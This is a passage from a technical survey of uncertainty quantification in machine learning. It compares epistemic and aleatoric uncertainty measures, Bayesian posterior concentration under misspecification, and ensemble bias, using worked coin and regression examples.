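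Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on ImageNet classifiers. With dropout, the pairwise measure scored 0.720 at detecting images of unfamiliar classes, up from 0.682 with the other measure, where 0.5 is chance. With an ensemble of different pre-trained networks, the two measures scored almost the same on this task (0.717 and 0.718). The pairwise measure did slightly worse with that ensemble at detecting photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong (0.880 against 0.890).

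### Measures for other losses

Another approach starts with the loss that matters for the task. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives measures from proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises by reporting honest probabilities. Let G(p) be the expected loss of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. Then

total = G(p̄)

aleatoric = Σ_h p(h | D) × G(p_h)

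epistemic = total − aleatoric

With log loss, G is the entropy and these are the usual terms. With squared error, G(p) = 1 − Σ_y p(y)², and the epistemic measure is the variance of each label's probability across the hypotheses, summed over the labels. This measure doesn't change when a belief shifts without changing its spread, but like raw variance, it can hide disagreement about rare classes.

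With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, G(p) = 1 − max_y p(y). *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that with this loss the epistemic measure is at its minimum of zero whenever every hypothesis has the same most probable label. If two networks give label A probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, the measure is zero, while the mutual information is 0.167 nats. Zero is right for someone who only has to name the most probable label, since that is A for both networks. But if A means "no disease", zero would be a poor guide for a doctor who needs to know whether the chance of disease is 1% or 45%.

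### Distances between beliefs

Sale and colleagues use distances instead of losses, defining each kind of uncertainty as the smallest distance from the current belief to any belief without it. A belief has no epistemic uncertainty if it puts all its probability on one prediction, and no aleatoric uncertainty if it puts probability only on predictions that give a single label probability 1.

They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If the distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, the measures are

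total = 1 − max_y p̄(y)

aleatoric = 1 − Σ_h p(h | D) × max_y p_h(y)

epistemic = min_q Σ_h p(h | D) × ½ Σ_y |p_h(y) − q(y)|

The last formula is simple because all of the probability has to move to a single prediction q, so the average distance it moves is the average distance to q. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on power networks, uses the corresponding result for squared distances.

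Sale and colleagues prove that their measures satisfy all of the revised properties. The measures have a fixed upper limit, unlike the pairwise divergence, and the epistemic measure does not change when a belief moves without changing its spread. However, the aleatoric and epistemic measures no longer sum to the total. If two equally probable hypotheses give heads a chance of 0.6 and 0.9, the total and aleatoric measures are both 0.25 and the epistemic measure is 0.15. The epistemic measure also no longer equals the information that a label is expected to provide, the property that makes mutual information useful for choosing data.

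The next table shows the measures for the two coins. Values in different rows are on different scales, and every aleatoric measure is zero for the trick coin.

| Measure | Unknown coin, aleatoric | Unknown coin, epistemic | Trick coin, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Pairwise divergence | 0.500 | 0.500 | infinite |
| Squared error | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
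| Zero-one loss | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The alternatives change the scale, the treatment of extreme probabilities or the way the terms combine, but all of them still give the trick coin more epistemic uncertainty than the unknown coin. According to the original criticism, the unknown coin should rank higher. Toure and Stephens use scores that divide disagreement among classes, which they also checked against a version of these properties. These scores are 0.167 for the unknown coin and 0.500 for the trick coin.

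Wimmer and colleagues suggest that ordinary probability may be the wrong way to represent complete ignorance. An observer could instead keep a set of possible distributions without assigning them probabilities. Researchers usually require such a set to include every mixture of its members. The trick coin and the unknown coin then have the same set, which contains every chance of heads from 0 to 1, so a measure based only on the set gives both coins the same value.

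*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) adapts the properties to regression, where models predict numbers. Entropy fails because it can be negative for continuous answers, and variance fails the requirement that flatter, more spread-out distributions count as more uncertain. The paper proposes measures based on the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. These measures satisfy all the adapted properties, though they satisfy one only in its weak form.

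### Uncertainty as expected loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* starts from a decision instead of a list of properties. Because it defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action, two people with the same beliefs can have different amounts of uncertainty if they face different losses. Its counterpart to epistemic uncertainty is the amount by which new data should reduce this expected loss:

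expected reduction = U(now) − E[U(after new data)]

Here U is that loss, and the average is over the data that the decision-maker might actually collect. As the amount of new data grows without limit, the reduction approaches the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the remaining uncertainty is irreducible.

This definition requires a loss, a method that turns data into predictions, and a plan for collecting the data. It doesn't require a posterior, so it also applies to a single network. Whether uncertainty is reducible can depend on the plan. For example, collecting more photographs of roads may do little to improve predictions about indoor scenes.

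In practice, a developer doesn't know what the new data will be and has to simulate them from the model. BALD, the active-learning score that equals the epistemic term, does this implicitly. Suppose the unknown coin's true chance of heads is θ. After unlimited tosses, the observer knows θ and the predictive entropy is H(θ). The initial entropy was log 2, so the reduction is log 2 − H(θ), which is 0.693 nats for a coin that always lands heads and zero for a fair coin. BALD is 0.193 nats in both cases because it averages the reduction over every θ the observer considers possible. This estimate is correct on average if every bias is equally common among coins, but it can be far off for a particular coin.

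Bickford Smith and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated tosses of a fair coin and exact Bayesian updating. In the long run, the predictive entropy converges to 0.693 nats. With a uniform prior, an observer who has seen one head gives heads a probability of 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.637 nats. The BALD estimate of how much further tosses will reduce this entropy is 0.137 nats, but they will eventually raise it by 0.057. The error is therefore 0.193 nats, which is larger than the estimate. After ten tosses with five heads, the error falls to 0.040 nats. In their simulations, which used up to 1,000 tosses and 50 repetitions, the error also shrank as data accumulated.

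The experiment used the exact posterior and a model that could represent the fair coin perfectly. The error came entirely from having too few tosses to predict the later ones.

BALD is nevertheless useful for choosing data. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe active-learning experiments where it led to better predictions than choosing the inputs with the highest total uncertainty, even though total uncertainty was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that BALD works because it estimates how much information the next label will give about the model's parameters more accurately than it estimates the long-run reduction. For the unknown coin before any tosses, BALD's estimate of this short-run gain is exact whatever the true bias, because a head and a tail are equally informative. The short-run gain matters more in active learning because only a few labels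 are added at a time.

### The case for mutual information

Kirsch defends mutual information as a measure of how far additional data could reduce predictive uncertainty. He writes that this requires only that training responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way, and he cites studies in which mutual information performed well against alternatives. The fair coin shows that meeting this condition does not guarantee a correct estimate in a particular case, because its observer responds to data in an exactly Bayesian way and the estimate still has the wrong sign. The defence holds on average over the cases the prior describes, provided that it describes them well. Kirsch and Yarin Gal made a more modest claim in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), which calls disagreement between models a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

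*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) offers a different defence. It derives mutual information from a loss, so that nobody has to choose it from a list of candidates. The derivation reverses the usual log loss by drawing labels from the model's hypotheses and scoring them with the true label distribution, p*:

Σ_h p(h | D) Σ_y p_h(y) × [−log p*(y)] = KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + epistemic term + aleatoric term

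If the true chance of heads is 75%, the expected loss for the unknown coin is 0.144 + 0.193 + 0.500 = 0.837 nats. For someone who believes they have a trick coin, it is 0.144 + 0.693 + 0 = 0.837 nats. The first term in each sum is the bias, the gap between the average prediction and the truth, which cannot be determined from the other two terms.

Repeating the derivation with squared error gives the variance measure instead. From this point of view, mutual information and variance are answers to different questions, and the properties that Wimmer and colleagues require are constraints on the loss. This explains why the measures disagree, but it doesn't justify starting from the reversed loss. For a coin that always lands heads, the reversed loss is infinite for any prediction that gives tails a nonzero probability. The paper argues that a heavy penalty is appropriate for predicting things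 that cannot happen. A critic who wants to measure ignorance about the coin's bias could still reject any starting point that considers only the next toss.

Under this derivation, whether disagreement counts as "epistemic" also depends on how a developer uses the networks. Suppose two networks give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the developer plans to deploy one of them at random, their 0.637 nats of disagreement reflect uncertainty about which one will be chosen. If the developer deploys their average instead, the same 0.637 nats are part of a single predictor's entropy. In another decomposition, which averages over possible training sets, disagreement among an ensemble's members has a minus sign because it offsets the individual networks' errors.

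## What a concentrated posterior establishes

Mutual information and its alternatives all assign zero epistemic uncertainty when the hypotheses agree. Bayes' rule tends to produce this agreement as data accumulate, even if the shared prediction is wrong.

### When concentration means knowledge

A posterior that concentrates on the true hypothesis represents knowledge. Wimmer explains that this requires a set of hypotheses that contains the true one, a prior that gives it positive probability, and enough data. When the hypotheses form a continuous range, such as every bias from 0 to 1, no single one has positive probability, so the prior must instead give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

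The amount of data needed to concentrate a posterior depends on the rival hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and an observer initially considers that hypothesis and one rival equally probable. Each toss raises the log odds of the true hypothesis by an average of KL(truth ‖ rival). If the rival is a fair coin, this average is 0.193 nats, and the odds reach 1,000 to 1 after about 36 tosses. If the rival is a coin that lands heads 79% of the time, the average is 0.0003 nats, and reaching the same odds takes about 22,600 tosses. The delay does little harm, because predicting 79% instead of 80% increases the expected log loss by only 0.0003 nats per toss.

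*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) generalises Schwartz's 1965 consistency theorem. The theorem requires that, for any chosen distance from the truth, there is a statistical test that, with enough data, reliably separates the truth from all the hypotheses beyond that distance. No test can separate two hypotheses that differ only on inputs absent from the data, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

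### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem describes the shape and speed of the concentration. It applies to models that have a fixed number of parameters and make predictions that change smoothly with those parameters. The parameters must be *identifiable*, meaning that different values always give different predictions, and the prior density must be positive around the true value. The *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the expected log loss rises as the parameters move away from their true value, must be positive in every direction.

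Under these conditions, as the number of examples n grows, the posterior approaches a bell curve that does not depend on the prior. The curve is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter setting that fits the data best, and its covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by n. Laplace had results of this kind by 1820, and the theorem is named for work by Bernstein in 1917 and von Mises in 1931.

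For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the Fisher information per toss is 1/(0.7 × 0.3), so the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.046 after 100 tosses and 0.0046 after 10,000. The epistemic term is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.00005 after 10,000. If many observers each tossed the coin n times, the average log loss of their predictions would also be about 1/(2n) higher than if they knew the coin's bias. In this case, a small epistemic term is a sound estimate of the extra loss an observer should expect from not knowing the bias.

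The theorem also implies that a region containing 95% of the posterior probability will contain the true parameters in about 95% of repeated experiments. Someone who rejects the prior can still accept this guarantee, but it depends on the model being correct.

### Many weights, one function

Neural networks generally violate the identifiability condition. In a network with more neurons than it needs, the posterior over the weights can stay spread out even after the data have fully determined the function. David Rügamer analyzes this for networks with one hidden layer in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*.

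Suppose the true function needs one neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2. The neuron computes 2 × max(0, 2x), which is 4x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. A network with two neurons can divide the work between them. One neuron takes a share c and the other takes 1 − c, and each neuron's weights are the original weights multiplied by the square root of its share:

| Share of first neuron | First neuron's weights | Second neuron's weights | Output at x = 1 | Sum of squared weights |
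|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 1 | 1.73 and 1.73 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 8 |

The square root is necessary because a neuron's output depends on the product of its two weights. The usual prior, a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so it gives every split the same density. Every split also has the same likelihood, so even unlimited data would reveal the function but not the split. Changing a single neuron's weights from 2 and 2 to 4 and 1 also preserves the function, but it raises the sum of squares from 8 to 17, so the prior gives the new weights a lower density.

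The entropy formulas depend on the weights only through the predictions. Every split gives the same predictions, so the epistemic term and the variance of the predictions are both zero.

Rügamer checked the theory on data generated by a five-neuron network. He fitted networks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons to between 64 and 16,384 examples, and the sampled shares closely followed the distribution he had derived. The theory also predicts that the variance of each spare neuron's weights falls in proportion to 1/M as the number of neurons, M, grows, although the split as a whole remains just as undetermined. Small variances for individual weights are therefore poor evidence that the data have determined a wide network's weights.

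Rügamer counts this remaining spread as epistemic uncertainty. It is a lack of knowledge about the weights that doesn't affect knowledge of the labels, but it matters for methods that use the weights directly. In one of his experiments, a network learned several tasks in turn while protecting the weights that seemed important for earlier tasks. The spread distorted the estimates of importance, and the network became too resistant to change.

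### When no hypothesis is true

The conditions so far require one of the candidate hypotheses to be true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. He adds that more data usually reduce the effect of a poor prior but generally do not fix misspecification.

Suppose an observer of a fair coin allows only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 10% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives them equal prior probability. Exactly half of the tosses land heads. The table shows, in nats, the epistemic term and the extra expected log loss from using the average prediction instead of the true probability.

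| Tosses | Posterior probability of 80% | Epistemic term | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.057 | 0.161 |
| 50 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000006 | 0.223 |

After 50 tosses, the odds in favour of the 10% hypothesis are about 6 in 10 million. The epistemic term is almost zero, yet the expected log loss of each prediction is 0.223 nats higher than it would be using the true probability. The data have also made the predictions worse. Before the first toss, the prediction was the average of the two hypotheses, 45%, which is close to the truth. Bayes' rule assumes that one of the two hypotheses is correct, so evidence against 10% counts in favour of 80%, and the prediction moves from 45% to almost 80%.

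The posterior moves to 80% because that hypothesis has the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, 0.223 nats against 0.511. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that, under conditions on the prior and the available tests that resemble those for a correct model, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, however large that divergence is. This hypothesis may not be the nearest in percentage points. For a coin that lands heads 43% of the time, 10% is nearer, but the posterior still concentrates on 80% because its divergence is smaller.

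Jewson reviews an interpretation of Bayes' rule that doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true. Among all distributions over the hypotheses, the posterior maximises the evidence lower bound, the quantity used in variational inference, so it is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. Under this interpretation, the concentrated posterior in the table establishes that 80% fits the tosses much better than 10% does, but not whether 80% fits them well.

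### What happens to the aleatoric term

In the coin example, the aleatoric term approaches the entropy of the 80% hypothesis, 0.500 nats, which is below the coin's true entropy of 0.693 nats. The observer expects a log loss of 0.500 nats per toss but averages 0.916.

A misspecified model can also make the aleatoric term too high. Suppose each example has two inputs, each equal to −1 or 1, and the label is A if they match and B if they differ. All four combinations are equally common and the labels contain no noise. A logistic regression computes its prediction from a weighted sum of the inputs, and no weighted sum can represent this rule, although a small neural network with a hidden layer could learn it perfectly. The regression's best fit sets every weight to zero and gives each label a probability of one half. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on those weights. The epistemic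 term goes to zero and the aleatoric term to 0.693 nats, so the decomposition attributes all of the uncertainty to noise that does not exist.

The log loss also makes the closest hypothesis sensitive to a few extreme observations, because the loss grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero. Suppose a model assumes that measurements follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and 99 measurements are 10 and one is 1,000. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is centred at 19.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is concentrated far from every measurement.

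A posterior can be centred on the right value and still have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². The posterior concentrates on the true mean, but its width after n measurements doesn't depend on σ. If σ is 3, the 95% interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If σ is below 1, the interval is wider than it needs to be. When a model is misspecified, the width of the posterior need not match how much the estimate varies between datasets, as it would in a correctly specified model.

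### Posteriors that do not settle

When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior can concentrate on either one. If the observer of the fair coin allows only 20% and 80% as the probability of heads, the odds in favour of 80% are 4 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference follows a random walk. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that it is at least 4 in either direction, so that the odds favour one hypothesis by 256 to 1 or more and the epistemic term is 0.003 nats or less. The observer is then nearly certain of that hypothesis, but may later become nearly certain of the other.

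Concentration can also fail when there is a single closest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with simple regression problems. In one, a fair coin flip determines how each example is generated. After heads, the input x is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output y is pure noise around zero. After tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The candidate hypotheses are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, with Gaussian noise of the same variance at every x.

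The true curve, y = 0, is the simplest of these polynomials, and the prior gives the simplest polynomials substantial probability. Combined with half the noise variance that follows heads, this curve is also the closest hypothesis to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Yet in the main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the data increased. With 100 examples, the polynomial version produced a wavy average curve with a large squared error.

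The only misspecification is in the noise, which is zero at one point and positive elsewhere. The examples at that point cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the true curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary Bayesian inference worked well.

The explanation resembles that of the 45% prediction before the first coin toss. A mixture of several wrong hypotheses can have a lower log loss than the best single one. The posterior can therefore remain spread over complex curves that predict well when averaged but poorly individually. Grünwald and van Ommen find that ordinary Bayesian inference is fine when the goal is low log loss, but fails when the goal is a small squared error or a reliable estimate of it. In a related experiment with a single large model, the posterior eventually concentrated on the best hypothesis, but only after far more data than a correct model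 would need.

Their result shows that a misspecified posterior does not always converge to the closest hypothesis, contrary to common belief. Theorems that guarantee this convergence need stronger conditions than those for correct models. But this failure has a visible sign, because it requires a posterior that has not concentrated. The failure in the two-hypothesis coin example is harder to detect because the posterior concentrates quickly and shows no disagreement. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether their effect occurs in real data.

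### Can a large network still be wrong?

The examples with two coins and a logistic regression may be relevant to deep learning too. Jewson warns that even very complex models may be misspecified. A flexible curve, for instance, does not guarantee a correct description of the noise. The polynomials in the regression example included the true curve, but inference still failed. Wimmer, following Hüllermeier and Waegeman, assumes that the set of hypotheses contains the true one, because a large network can approximate almost any continuous function and some setting of its weights should therefore come close to the truth.

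Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, grant that large networks can represent the truth, but argue that this removes only one of five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

| Source | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Approximation error | The gap between the truth and the best hypothesis available |
| Estimation bias | The gap between the best hypothesis and the average result of training |
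| Data uncertainty | Variation in the result from one training set to another |
| Procedural uncertainty | Variation due to random starting weights and the order of the examples |
| Distributional uncertainty | Differences between the training data and the data the model meets in use |

Making a model more flexible reduces its approximation error. Estimation bias remains because a flexible model trained on limited data needs regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or an early end to training. Regularisation stops the network from fitting noise, but it also shifts every trained network away from the truth in a similar way. The networks then differ less but share more error, so a method that measures only the variation between them will give a lower estimate of uncertainty.

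The same thing happens when estimating a single number. Suppose the true value is 10, measurements have a noise variance of 1, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If four measurements average exactly 10, the posterior has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The prior allows the true value, but that value is 4.5 standard deviations from the posterior mean. If an ensemble were trained with the equivalent penalty, every member would arrive at 8 because the penalised loss has only one minimum, so the members would show no disagreement despite an error of 2.

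More data would reduce this estimation bias, unlike the error in the coin example, which no number of tosses can remove. With 99 measurements that average 10, the posterior's centre is 9.9 and its standard deviation is 0.1. But the ensemble's disagreement is zero with either four or 99 measurements, so it does not show how far the bias has fallen.

### How shared error becomes noise

Many regression networks output both a mean and a variance for each input. Training lowers the log loss of the resulting bell curve, which, apart from a constant, is

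(y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v

where μ is the predicted mean and v the predicted variance. For a fixed μ, the average loss is lowest when v equals the average squared distance between the labels and μ. Those distances include both the noise and the network's own error. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive the consequence:

learned variance = true noise variance + squared error of the mean

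In the example with a true value of 10, a network that predicts 8 would learn a variance of 1 + 2² = 5. Its aleatoric term would be five times too high, and its epistemic estimate would still be zero. The formula holds when the predicted mean does not depend on the noise in the labels. If the network overfits, its predicted mean follows that noise, and the learned variance is too low instead.

Jiménez and colleagues base their argument on this formula. (Their main text has the observed label in place of the noise-free one, which would count the noise twice, but their appendix has the correct version.) Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies had usually judged these networks by their predictive accuracy and not compared the learned variance with the true noise, so the error was easy to miss.

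### A regression test with known noise

To measure the effect, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a curve they knew:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

The noise has a variance of x⁴. On the left, where x is below 0.4, there is almost no noise, but the curve goes through about seven and a half waves. On the right, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. About 18% of the inputs fall on the left, so a training set of 100 examples has roughly 18 points to cover the waves.

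A method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly would show high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left. An ensemble of ten networks showed the opposite, because the networks agreed on a curve that missed most of the waves. Their agreement made the epistemic estimate low, and the missed waves appeared as noise. With more data, the networks agreed even more closely, but the estimated noise on the left remained too high.

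The next table compares the epistemic variance with the networks' systematic error, averaged over the test inputs. The paper reports this error in the units of y, so the table shows its square, which has the same units as the variance.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Squared error, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Squared error, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
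| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |

For the ensembles and dropout, the networks' shared error is about two to four times the variance that measures their disagreement. For the other three methods, the epistemic variance is at least as large as the squared error, and for the last two it is many times larger. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high values to a failure to learn the curve, and recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. But judging by their own figures for the last two methods, an estimate can also be far too high. The Monte Carlo run had only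 200 samples, so it is weak evidence about the exact posterior.

They also trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets of the same size to measure how much the predictions vary when both the data and the random seed change. With 100 examples, the variance was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's estimate, which reflects only the variation due to the random seed.

### The same test on taxi journeys

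Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment on New York taxi journeys, predicting the logarithm of each journey's duration. They trained each method on about 12,000 journeys, 1% of the training data. They estimated the true noise by training five networks on all 1.2 million journeys.

The ensemble's epistemic variance was 0.0083, compared with 0.0129 when both the data and the seeds varied, so it missed about a third of the variation. But its average noise estimate, about 0.122, differed from the reference by only 0.0004. The noise inflation that was clear in the artificial data was almost absent on average, although the gap was larger for journeys on which the networks had more bias.

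This result is less reassuring than it looks because the reference is itself a learned variance, which by the formula above includes the squared error of the five networks that produced it. Any error that persists with 1.2 million journeys would appear in both numbers and cancel in the comparison. The test can therefore detect bias that more data removes, but not bias that all the networks share at every size.

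### Bias and the prior

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that methods based on a distribution over predictions cannot include bias, because they have no access to the truth. For an ensemble, this follows directly from measuring disagreement among its members. For an exact posterior, the conclusion depends on the prior.

In the measurement example, the posterior variance after four measurements is 0.2. If true values came from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error of the posterior mean, including its bias towards zero, would also be 0.2. The posterior therefore accounts for bias correctly on average over the cases that the prior describes. It was badly wrong about the true value of 10 because that value is ten standard deviations from the prior's mean, so the prior had almost excluded it.

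This moves the problem to the choice of prior, which is hard to defend for large networks. Developers usually give each weight a Gaussian prior centered at zero because it is convenient. Few could say which functions this prior makes probable, or whether those include a curve with seven waves on the left.

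## Inputs the training data say nothing about

The choice of prior matters most for inputs unlike any in the training data, because hypotheses that disagree about those inputs may fit the data equally well. In that case, more data from the same source won't resolve the disagreement. Young reduces this situation to an example with one hidden bit and uses it to dispute the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

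### A hidden bit

Inputs come from two regions, A and B. In region A, every label is the result of a fair coin toss. In region B, every label equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and never changes. All the training examples lie in region A, and the task is to predict a label in region B.

There are two hypotheses, one for each value of the bit. Both give every label in region A a probability of one half, so each training example multiplies their likelihoods by the same factor, and their posterior probabilities stay at one half however many examples there are. In region B, one hypothesis gives label 0 a probability of one, and the other gives label 1 a probability of one. The total uncertainty there is log 2, or 0.693 nats, and all of it is epistemic because the aleatoric term is zero. A single label from region B reveals the bit and reduces the epistemic term to zero.

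The same pattern holds when labels are noisy. If labels in region B match the bit only 90% of the time, the epistemic term is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats for any amount of training data from outside region B. On average, one label from region B lowers it to 0.146 nats, two to 0.083 and three to 0.041.

Complete separation of the two regions is an extreme case. If one training example in 1,000 comes from region B, the noisy version's term averages 0.347 nats after 100 examples, 0.21 after 1,000 and less than 0.02 after 10,000. Young proves that any overlap eventually removes the term, but the number of examples required is inversely proportional to the overlap.

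### Two meanings of "epistemic"

Researchers commonly use "epistemic" both for the mutual-information term and for whatever more training data would remove. In the noise-free example, the two meanings give opposite answers, shown here in nats:

| Meaning of "epistemic" | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| The mutual-information term | 0.693 | 0 |
| What more training data would remove | 0 | 0.693 |

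The second row follows because there are only two categories, so anything not epistemic must be aleatoric. But someone who knew the bit would have no uncertainty, so "noise" is the wrong description. No classification fits both meanings in this case.

One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts this, but points out that the definition must then specify which data, as the earlier definition based on expected loss does. Some recent descriptions are already cautious. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a calibration method for classifiers, defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the process behind the data, and describes it only as expected to shrink with more training data. Jain and Bates interpret a high value as a reason to collect more data "in this region", which would reduce the uncertainty in the example.

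Young argues that researchers still use the narrower meaning in practice. They validate estimates by showing that they fall as the training set grows, and at least one popular method includes this decrease in its formula. Some systems also respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. Young's criticism of these systems does not apply to an active-learning system that can request the label of the puzzling input itself, since that label would reveal the bit.

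Young cites *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) as an example of treating "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. But D'Angelo and Henning raise the same doubt in their supplement. They note that hypotheses may still disagree outside the range of the data even with infinitely many examples, and they question whether this should count as epistemic, though they keep the word for lack of a better one.

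Young's solution is to divide uncertainty into three kinds:

- *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains even for someone who knows the true hypothesis.
- *Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty* disappears with enough additional data from the training source.
- *Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty* disappears only with data collected in a different way.

A single prediction can contain aleatoric, sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible uncertainty. Suppose a model reads a scan from a new machine, and the chance of disease is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%. More scans from the old machines would eventually show whether the chance is one of the two low values or one of the two high ones. Only labelled scans from the new machine would show which value in the pair is right. The total uncertainty of 0.693 nats consists of 0.468 aleatoric, 0.193 sample-reducible and 0.032 mechanism-reducible.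 The usual epistemic term combines the last two into 0.225 nats, so the hospital cannot tell from it how much uncertainty more scans from the old machines would remove.

*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) shows something similar in a simulation with trained networks. Sixty networks learned to predict the shape and colour of peas from the traits of the parent plants, but every training example came from crossing two round yellow plants. The networks then predicted the offspring of a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Among the networks with nearly the lowest test loss, the average distance from their mean prediction, summed over the four types of pea, was 0.095. It was 0.029 among networks whose training data included offspring from this second cross and a label for each type of cross. The simulation did not measure how much more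 peas from the original cross would have reduced the spread.

### What an observation is worth

Young also derives a formula for how much a new observation should reduce the epistemic term. Let J be the hidden quantity, Y the label to predict and Z the new observation, with all probabilities conditional on the existing data. Then

expected reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term is the information that the observation gives about J. The second is the information it would still give to someone who already knew Y. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which allows the information that Y and Z together give about J to be added up in either order:

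I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z)

Rearranging this gives I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z), the epistemic term before the observation minus its expected value afterwards, on one side.

In the noise-free example, a label from region B gives 0.693 nats of information about the hidden bit. Someone who already knew Y would learn nothing from it, so its value is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693. A label from region A has a value of zero. If a third region has its own hidden bit, a label from there also gives 0.693 nats about the unknown quantities, but someone who knew Y would learn just as much from it, so its value for the prediction in region B is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. BALD, the active-learning rule described earlier, uses only the first term, so it would rate labels from region B and the third region equally.

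The reduction can also be negative. Suppose J and Y are independent fair bits and a sensor reports whether they are equal. Before the report, J gives no information about Y, so the epistemic term is zero. After the report, J determines Y and the term is 0.693 nats. The total uncertainty has not changed, but all of it has moved from aleatoric to epistemic. Unlike an ordinary training example, this sensor has to read the outcome that the learner is trying to predict.

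Young's second case uses ordinary examples and Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The hidden bit selects one of two such processes. They are identical between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lie, but outside that range the second produces curves with larger swings. At an input of 4, the epistemic term rose from 0.01154 nats with two training examples to 0.01446 with 32.

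The rise happens because the examples make both processes' predictions more precise. With few examples, each process predicts a wide, bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, and the two overlap almost completely. More examples determine the curve's height near the edge of the range, which narrows both predictions. The second process multiplies that height by a larger factor, so the overlap shrinks. The effect fades with distance, and at an input of 8 it was too small to measure.

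The epistemic term can grow in Young's example because the bit selects only a process and does not determine the curve, so uncertainty about the curve counts as aleatoric. More data reduce the total and this aleatoric part, while the small part due to the bit grows. The earlier result, that under the exact posterior a new example never raises the epistemic term on average, holds if each hypothesis fixes the label probabilities at every input, as a network's weights do. It would apply here if the hypotheses were complete curves. The effect of data on the epistemic term therefore depends on which unknown quantities count as the hypothesis.

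### Networks that all learn the average

The noisy two-region example also tests whether an ensemble can detect the missing information. If the networks were sampled from the true posterior, half would give the label 1 a probability of 0.9 and half would give it 0.1, and their disagreement would produce the correct estimate, 0.368 nats.

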